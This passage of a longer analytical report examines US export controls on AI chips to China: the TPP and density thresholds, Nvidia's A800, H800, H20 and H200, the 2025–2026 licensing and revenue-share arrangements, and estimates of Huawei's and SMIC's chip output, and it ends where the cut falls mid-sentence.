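The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if both its computing power and the speed of its links to other chips reached set thresholds. Nvidia soon began selling China versions of its chips with the same computing power but slower links. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 cut from 900 to 400. Slower links hinder training a model across thousands of chips, but programmers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

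BIS named no products, but it wrote in 2023 that some unrestricted chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. Its new rule dropped the condition on link speed, as the National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023) explains. The limit of 4,800 now applied on its own. BIS also renamed the measure total processing performance (TPP) and gave it an exact formula:

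TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. By industry convention it counts as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. If the two numbers multiplied have different bit lengths, the formula uses the longer one. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

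A limit on TPP alone would have left another way around the rule. Suppose Nvidia cut an H100 into four smaller chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit, and a buyer could get the same total computing power by ordering four times as many. BIS therefore added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

Each of the four small chips would have the same density as the original, because both its TPP and its area would be a quarter of the original's. The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries use at about 16 nm and below. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's density by attaching a large piece of cheap, older silicon.

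The table gives the October 2023 limits for data center chips going to China.

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Apply for a license, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Apply for a license, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS |
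| Anything lower | Anything lower | Nothing under these limits |

After a notification, BIS had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead without a license. The table still has a gap at the bottom, since cutting an H100 into ten pieces would yield chips with a TPP of about 1,583, just under the lowest limit. But connecting ten times as many chips takes more equipment and power and slows training, so this is probably not an attractive way to build a large system.

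### The sums for the H100 and the H20

Nvidia advertises the most powerful version of the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The rule doesn't allow this assumption, so the relevant speed is half that, 1,979 trillion operations or about 990 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second. The TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,830. Dividing it by the die area of 814 mm² gives a density of 19.4. Both figures are more than three times the level at which an exporter needs a license.

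The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. It uses the same 814 mm² die with much of its computing power switched off, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 at which exporters would have had to notify BIS. The same computing power on a die half the size would have had a density of 5.8 and required notification.

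| Nvidia chip | Link speed (gigabytes/s) | TPP | Performance density | License needed for China, 2022 rule | License needed for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,830 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,830 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

After seeing reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, BIS also used the 2023 rule to extend the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It said it would normally approve sales there. Companies with headquarters in China needed a license wherever they were buying. BIS was also concerned about Chinese companies renting computing power abroad, but for the moment it only asked for comments on what to do.

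### High-bandwidth memory

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, yet it is better at some of the work of running AI models. To produce each token of text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second and can produce at most 57. The H100 is faster when it serves many users at once, because it can then read each parameter once and use it for all of them. TPP does not account for memory, so it is a better guide to a chip's usefulness for training than for running a finished model.

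The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted HBM itself in December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justifies the restriction on the grounds that advanced AI models need HBM's capacity and speed. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the memory stack. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, delivers about 820 gigabytes per second from a little over 110 mm², or about 7 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. All HBM in production at the time exceeded the limit.

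This restriction targeted Chinese chip designers. A company that got its processors from a Chinese foundry still needed HBM from a South Korean or American supplier. The foreign direct product rule also covers the Korean companies because they use American technology. The restriction did not apply separately to HBM already packaged with a processor, so it did not stop sales of the H20.

The same rule restricted more manufacturing tools and extended US authority over tools from other countries. BIS said China was responding to the earlier controls by funding its own toolmakers and building more plants. How far the controls have held back Chinese chipmakers is still disputed.

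### The effect on American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on the cost to American companies. It studies what happens to a US company when BIS puts one of its Chinese customers on a restricted list. The researchers collected every addition to and removal from three such lists by hand, covering 732 Chinese organizations, 497 of them corporations. They used a database of business relationships to find the organizations' American suppliers, and compared these suppliers with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry at the same time.

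The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the law required, but also dropped other Chinese customers. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), a summary by the same researchers, reports that the suppliers ended 50% to 75% more of their relationships with Chinese customers of any kind and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. They did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries over the next three years.

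The suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% in the 20 days after an announcement, after adjusting for the factors that usually move share prices. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value and the group lost $130 billion in total, which implies about 150 suppliers. Revenue, profits, employment and bank lending also fell. Capital expenditure did not fall, which the researchers take as a sign that the companies' long-term prospects had changed little.

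The comparison with similar companies is fairly convincing evidence that the listings caused these losses. It is less clear how well the results apply to the October 2022 rule, because the study measures the effect of adding individual customers to a list, mostly before that date, while the rule restricted a type of product for a whole country. Makers of AI chips also had other buyers waiting. When supply is short, a GPU that Nvidia can't sell in China can go to an American data center, so Nvidia's losses were probably smaller than its Chinese sales suggest. Toolmakers are more exposed, because a machine for a Chinese plant may have no other buyer.

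Larger estimates of the damage usually assume much broader restrictions. ITIF (2025) projected that a complete decoupling of the United States and China would mean almost 500,000 fewer jobs in downstream industries, on top of losses in the chip industry.

### Early objections and BIS's replies

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and answered them in the 2023 rule. Several commenters worried that, because American companies invest part of their Chinese revenue in research on new technology, losing that revenue could eventually shrink the lead the controls are supposed to protect. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* makes a similar argument, citing the fall in profits that Crosignani and colleagues found. BIS replied that it had kept the controls narrow for this reason, but that commercial concerns could not stop it from acting on national security.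 This doesn't really answer the objection that weaker companies are a security problem too. Still, the AI boom has made the objection much less pressing for Nvidia, which became the world's largest chip vendor while under these controls.

Others thought the rule was too complicated for non-specialists and expected cautious companies to turn down legal business. BIS disagreed that it was too complicated, but simplified the formula and added a list of warning signs for exporters. The commenters seem to have been right that companies would turn down legal business. Crosignani and colleagues found suppliers dropping Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably for fear that those customers would pass goods on to listed companies.

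The lack of support from allies was a bigger problem. If only American companies stop selling, their foreign competitors can take the orders. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of the listed Chinese companies increased their revenue. They cite ASML, which sold China more lithography machines until the Dutch government restricted them under American pressure. Commenters asked BIS to let American companies sell for civilian use wherever foreign companies offered an equivalent, but BIS did not agree. It planned to propose its controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on sensitive exports, but the group decides by consensus, so Russia, a member, could block them. Separate deals were more realistic, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls on chipmaking tools.

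A related objection was that the controls would help Chinese suppliers by removing their American competition. BIS acknowledged this possibility but said it had concentrated on items that China needed and could not yet make, and that it would adjust the controls as this changed.

Fixed limits also become outdated as chips improve, because a limit set for the best data center processors begins to cover ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, already had a TPP of about 5,300 when it went on sale in October 2022. The 2023 rule exempted chips not meant for data centers if their TPP was below 4,800 and allowed exporters to notify BIS about the more powerful ones. BIS promised to review the limits regularly, which also gives it a chance to restrict chips designed to avoid them. It took a year to restrict the A800 and H800. The H20 needed no license until April 2025,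 about 18 months after the 2023 rule, when the government imposed a requirement by writing to Nvidia, without changing the formula.

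## Selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China, 2025 and 2026

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, about a tenth of its revenue. On April 9, before the quarter ended, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the chip to China. The government allowed the sales again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December it also approved sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's computing power. By then China's government was discouraging its companies from buying either chip.

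### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia had few buyers for the H20 outside China. It first warned investors of a $5.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, then reduced this to $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of orders that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

Huang lobbied Trump to lift the restriction, and in mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licenses. In August it became public that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for the licenses, and that AMD had agreed to the same terms for its MI308. The legal basis was doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging for license applications. The arrangement was also hard to defend on security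 grounds, because a payment to the Treasury would not reduce any danger posed by China having the H20.

China's internet regulator responded within weeks, summoning Nvidia on July 31 to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including hidden tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied the allegations. Officials then urged Chinese companies not to buy the chip. In August Nvidia thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political conditions allowed. It sold about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the November earnings call, which attributes the shortfall to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. The US government's 15% share of those sales would have been $7.5 million.

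### The H200 and the 25% share

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the sales. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP, the export rules' measure of computing power, is the same, at about 15,830.

The US government collects its 25% as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). This route probably makes the payment easier to defend in court than an export tax.

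### The rule of January 15, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, narrowly qualifies, while Nvidia's Blackwell exceeds both limits. The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so exports to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still face a presumption of denial.

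The volume limit restricts the total TPP of a chip sent to China and Macau to 50% of the total that American users have received since that chip went on sale. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have a limit of zero. The H200 has a high limit because American companies bought so many when it was new.

Exporters must also certify that their sales to China won't delay any American order for advanced chips or take foundry capacity from chips meant for American users. TSMC makes the H200 on a process from its 5/4-nm family, which is fully booked, so a strict reading of the condition would allow Nvidia to sell little beyond the chips it already had in stock.

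An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment in the country before export, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The laboratory confirms the chip's computing power, memory and link speed, which guards against a seller shipping a better chip than the license allows, but testing can't show who will use the chip.

The rule relies on information from the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, weapons or intelligence use, describe the security of the site, and explain how the buyer will screen anyone who rents the chips remotely. It must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from eight countries, including China. For a Chinese cloud company such as Alibaba, this could mean giving the US government a list of its customers.

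Cloud companies must also promise not to share the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained on the chips with users not named in the license, unless BIS agrees. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so the rule, read literally, would stop them from doing this with models trained on licensed H200s. BIS promises to routinely check exporters' certifications, but inspecting a data center in China requires the Chinese government's cooperation.

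The rule's stated purpose is to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capability or supply, or from taking scarce foundry capacity. That is a much weaker goal than Sullivan's, which was to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". In practice, the rule is close to the sliding scale Sullivan rejected, since by the end of 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chip.

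### From licenses to deliveries

BIS approved many more chips than China received. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved just over 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, released on November 19, 2026. If the volume limit applied to all of these licenses, American users must have received about 1.76 million chips of the same models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

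The approvals covered December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies accounted for over 30% of the chips sent to China.

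The four companies do make up 31% of the approvals, but McGuire's criticism needs two qualifications. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the license records are labeled "Approved, not shipped". Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses. The Commerce Department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

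Deliveries were slow mainly because of Beijing. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" chips had shipped and called the quantity "trivial". In August Beijing began to admit H200s case by case under its own import licenses. Each company's US license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) says this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

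*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia was still forecasting no data center revenue from China at the end of August. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). At $25,000 to $35,000 each, a plausible range for the H200, that would be about 70,000 to 95,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the approved number. AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would be $600 million if customs valued them at their sale price.

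Sales stopped again in November. Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12 amid a scandal over his relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of intelligence ties, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). No authority has publicly found that he violated export control laws. On November 17 his interim successor, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, and the company announced a board committee on national security and export controls.

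In early December 2026, Nvidia was not using an export route the government had opened for it. The Commerce Department was still defending its licensing under the January rule on November 20. AMD said only that it complied with export laws. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) notes that the policy could still tighten because Congress was debating the annual defense bill. On November 16, BIS had also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad.

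### How good the H200 is

The table compares the H200 with other Nvidia chips and with chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer. The Ascend 950DT is due at the end of 2026, and its figures are those Huawei announced in 2025.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 | 3,200 |
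| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 141 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia Blackwell B200 | 36,000 | 192 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 288 | 22,000 |

The H200 has about 1.3 times the computing power of the 910C and 1.5 times its memory bandwidth. Chinese developers also already have software that runs well on Nvidia chips, which makes the H200 more appealing than its hardware advantage alone would. Rubin, which began shipping in 2026, has nearly nine times the H200's computing power. If all 879,000 approved chips had been H200s, their combined computing power would have equaled that of about 100,000 Rubins.

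Older chips can still train large models if a developer has enough of them. For example, if training a model with one trillion parameters takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and each H200 runs at 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H200s would need almost a year. The 75,000 approved for Alibaba would need about 47 days, and Tencent's 150,000 about 23. The H200s that each company received were therefore useful but not transformative, while the approved quantities would have made a large difference.

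### The argument over selling

Huang's case for selling is largely about software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that code to Huawei's chips takes work. Each sale to a Chinese developer helps keep that developer on CUDA and denies Huawei revenue and a user who would help improve its software. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Huang also argues that the revenue strengthens the American industry. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

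Opponents of the sales argue that China has plenty of engineers and electricity but too few good chips, so selling it chips gives away the main American advantage. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has also opposed H200 sales. Opponents expect Beijing to replace Nvidia as soon as it can, whatever Washington allows the company to sell in the meantime. Companies on both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia would earn revenue from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

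The main question is whether an H200 sold to China replaces a Chinese chip or adds to China's total supply. If Huawei has unsold chips, Nvidia's sales take business from it, as Huang argues, but if Huawei can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's sales mostly add to China's computing power. The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest a severe shortage, which supports opponents of the sales, though buyers probably asked for more than they needed, as they usually do during a shortage.

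Chinese developers have also continued to rely on Nvidia, and the controls have not kept its chips out of China. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, but the research firm IDC estimated that it still had 34% of AI chip shipments there in the first half of 2026. Very few licensed H200s were delivered in those months, so most of these shipments must have been other chips, possibly including older stock, less powerful products and smuggled chips. A Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3 billion) built around restricted Nvidia chips, though that sum includes buildings and power systems, and some of the projects are only plans.

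The biggest problem for the theory of dependence is that China can decline to buy American chips. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and refused most H200 deliveries, although Chinese companies wanted the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry. Supporters of sales can reply that Beijing became so determined only after the controls began in 2022. That may be true, but resuming sales in 2025 did not change Beijing's position. Further restrictions would not necessarily be harmless, either. *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (Ng, 2026) cites analysts who expected tighter access to hurt Chinese AI companies in the short term but possibly speed up domestic chip development.

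Nvidia's accounts give little support to the claim that Chinese sales pay for American research. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centers that quarter. Its operating expenses, which include all its research, were $9.2 billion, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends. More revenue from China would hardly have changed how much it could spend on research. Huang has estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, which would add about 11% to Nvidia's revenue at its latest rate. That money would matter more in a downturn, when Nvidia would have chips to spare and Chinese orders could replace lost American ones.

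## Huawei, SMIC and China's own supply of AI chips

China has gone a long way toward replacing Nvidia in number of chips, but it is much further behind in computing power. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI accelerators in China in 2025, 41% of the market, compared with Nvidia's 55%, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Measured by computing power, China's total output in 2026 is probably about 5% of Nvidia's, and much of that depends on foreign parts that Chinese companies stockpiled and can't legally replace.

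Huawei shipped about half of the Chinese chips. It designs the Ascend line, SMIC now makes most of the processors, and CXMT is the main Chinese candidate to supply the HBM.

### How to estimate Huawei's output

Huawei doesn't publish production figures, so analysts estimate them from factory capacity. They multiply the number of wafers by the dies on each wafer and by the yield, then divide by the number of dies in a chip. They do the same for the memory and take the smaller result as the output.

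The table covers the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's flagship for late 2026. The 96-gigabyte version combines two processor dies of about 400 mm² with four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

| Step | Processors (SMIC) | HBM (CXMT) |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for chips finished in 2026 | 120,000 | about 100,000 |
| Dies on each wafer | about 140 | about 580 |
| Dies that work | 35% | 35% |
| Dies per stack | – | 8 |
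| Stacks that survive assembly | – | 70% |
| Huawei's share | 100% | 75% |
| Needed for each chip | 2 dies | 4 stacks |
| Chips that survive packaging | 80% | 80% |
| Possible output | about 2.4 million | about 270,000 |

For the processors, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. The table allocates a sixth of that to the 950DT. The table's yield figure comes from an illustration by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power. The illustration assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone chip, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter and a 35% yield for a 400 mm² die. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) cites an estimate of about 30% for the Ascend 910C, whose dies are two-thirds larger than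 the 950DT's. That would imply a yield of nearly 50% for the 950DT.

Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would use about 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so most of this increase would come too late for chips finished in 2026. The two HBM yields also come from their paper, and the die count assumes dies of about 110 mm².

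SMIC could therefore have half the yield the table assumes and still make far more processors than CXMT could supply with memory. Epoch AI's more detailed model, which also includes the small memory maker XMC, gives an estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM.

Huawei's total is much higher because it has other sources of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half of them would be 950PRs, a version with slower memory that probably isn't HBM. Another 430,000 would be older 910Cs with foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile, and about 80,000 would be 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

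Huawei's 950 has about half the computing power of an Nvidia H100, and its 910C has about four-fifths. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are therefore equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, because most of them belong to much faster generations. Huawei would produce 25% as many chips as Nvidia but only 3.8% as much computing power. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces, so China's total would be roughly 5% of Nvidia's.

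### Why the estimates differ

The table compares Epoch AI's estimate with two others. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, gives a median case and a deliberately high one.

| Year | Estimate | Huawei chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | McGuire, median case | 400,000 | about 2.5% |
| 2025 | McGuire, high case | 800,000 | about 5% |
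| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | about 6% |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | up to 300,000 | about 1% |
| 2026 | McGuire, median case | 1 million | under 3% |
| 2026 | McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4–5% |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 3.8% |

Patel and colleagues gave only chip counts. The 6% is based on the assumptions that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and that four-fifths were Blackwells, each equivalent to 2.3 H100s. The 1% is based on Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's output in 2026.

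For 2025, the higher estimates were right. IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China. McGuire had considered 800,000 an aggressive assumption, and the US Commerce Department had said in June 2025 that China would make only 200,000. But doubling the estimate adds only two or three percentage points to Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's.

The forecasts for 2026 differ mostly because of memory. Patel and colleagues assumed that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Ten days after they published, Huawei announced a roadmap that included the 950PR. But they seem to have been right about Chinese HBM. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, close to the 1.8 million that the inputs in the worked example give.

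Other estimates differ partly because analysts count different things. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei below 1% of its American competitors, but counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate of 1% to 2% that compares Huawei with all US production, including Nvidia's rivals. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese vendors will have about 13% of the world market in 2026, measured in units. It forecasts 2.12 million high-end chips, a rise of 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC's total for 2025 is almost twice as high, presumably because it includes less powerful chips.

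These estimates aren't fully independent, since Epoch AI takes its CXMT wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, which published Patel and Wang's work. McGuire also argues for keeping the export controls, and low Chinese output supports that case. But nobody in this group puts Huawei much above 6% of Nvidia, even at the top of their ranges.

### Lithography, memory and software

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, because ASML can't sell them to China. It uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to print finer patterns, which is slower and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors in a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20%. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own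 extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

Huawei's 950 has less computing power than its predecessor, the 910C. McGuire suspects this is because SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in large numbers. Epoch AI similarly thinks Huawei chose smaller dies, which are more likely to work, because the 950 relies much more on SMIC. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies. Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, and without them its output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower.

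Huawei plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, mainly by putting more silicon in each package. If it succeeds, its chip for late 2028 will come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. From 2030, Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits. This is much harder for an AI chip than for a phone chip, because both layers have to work and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. At the defect rate from the worked example, about half of stacked phone chips would work, but fewer than 2% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would.

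HBM is the tightest constraint on China's AI chip supply in 2026. CXMT can make plenty of ordinary DRAM, but it has trouble making the larger dies that HBM needs and stacking them without cracks or bad connections. It also has little financial reason to make HBM. According to Wang and colleagues, a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of CXMT's HBM, and it earned higher margins in 2026. CXMT's share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect the company's HBM capacity to reach 100,000 wafers a month in 2028, mostly because they expect the government to push for it.

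In the meantime, Huawei is still looking for memory abroad. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship will run largely on restricted memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The memory shortage also makes Chinese chips expensive. *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Huawei raised the 950DT's indicated price by 20% to 50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan ($37,000). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 would offer 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing power per dollar as the 950DT. At $37,000, the B300's advantage is more than sixfold.

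Software lowers the useful output further. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, called CANN, dates from 2018 and is far less mature. According to McGuire, researchers at DeepSeek found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, although its specifications suggest nearly 80%. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. Software is probably the easiest of the three problems to fix, because improving it doesn't require restricted equipment. Huawei has published much of CANN's code and added hardware support for the programming style that CUDA uses.

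Huawei makes up for weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, and the SuperPoD planned for late 2026 would link 8,192, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's standard rack. The 72 GPUs can all exchange data at full speed, while distant chips in a SuperPoD have to share connections that may become congested. A SuperPoD should therefore work best for jobs that programmers can divide so that most data moves only between neighboring chips. The chip shortage also limits this approach, since all the 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would fill only about 39 SuperPoDs.

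Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. That would still be about 1% of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia's will grow too. Measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running models, Huawei's output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's computing output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028. China could do a lot with that many chips, but it would still have far fewer than the US.

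### Did the controls slow China down or speed it up?

US controls both help and hurt Chinese chipmakers. The ban on Nvidia's best chips leaves them more customers, while the restrictions on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how many chips they can make.

Those who think the controls backfired can point to rapid growth in sales and investment. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU designer, increased its revenue by 147% in the first half of 2026 and nearly eliminated its losses, according to *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips came into use faster as the controls tightened, and developers are optimizing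 more models for them. Those developers' complaints and fixes should gradually improve Huawei's software, much as American developers have improved Nvidia's.

One senior official, Ding Xuexiang, leads both the Communist Party's science and technology commission and a group that directs research money to "bottleneck technologies", according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. China wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls of October 2022. The city of Hefei paid for about 80% of the first phase of CXMT's project, which began in 2016, and accepted years of losses. CXMT became the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker while Samsung and SK Hynix could still sell ordinary DRAM in China, so a Chinese chipmaker doesn't always need a ban on foreign competitors to grow.

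Patel and colleagues argue the opposite. They estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM for all the processors China could produce, but only about 300,000 without foreign HBM. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the controls. Huawei found other memory and was on course for about 1.5 million chips, so the gap is closer to threefold than seventeenfold. HBM was also scarce worldwide in 2026, so Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia for it even without controls.

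On balance, the controls have probably reduced Chinese output so far. A guaranteed market does little for production when a company can already sell everything it makes. Huawei's 910C had sold out by August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026), and more customers wouldn't get Huawei the HBM it needs to make more chips. The long-run effect is much less certain, because the money and experience Chinese firms gain now may help them overcome the shortages later.

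Three kinds of evidence would help settle the question:

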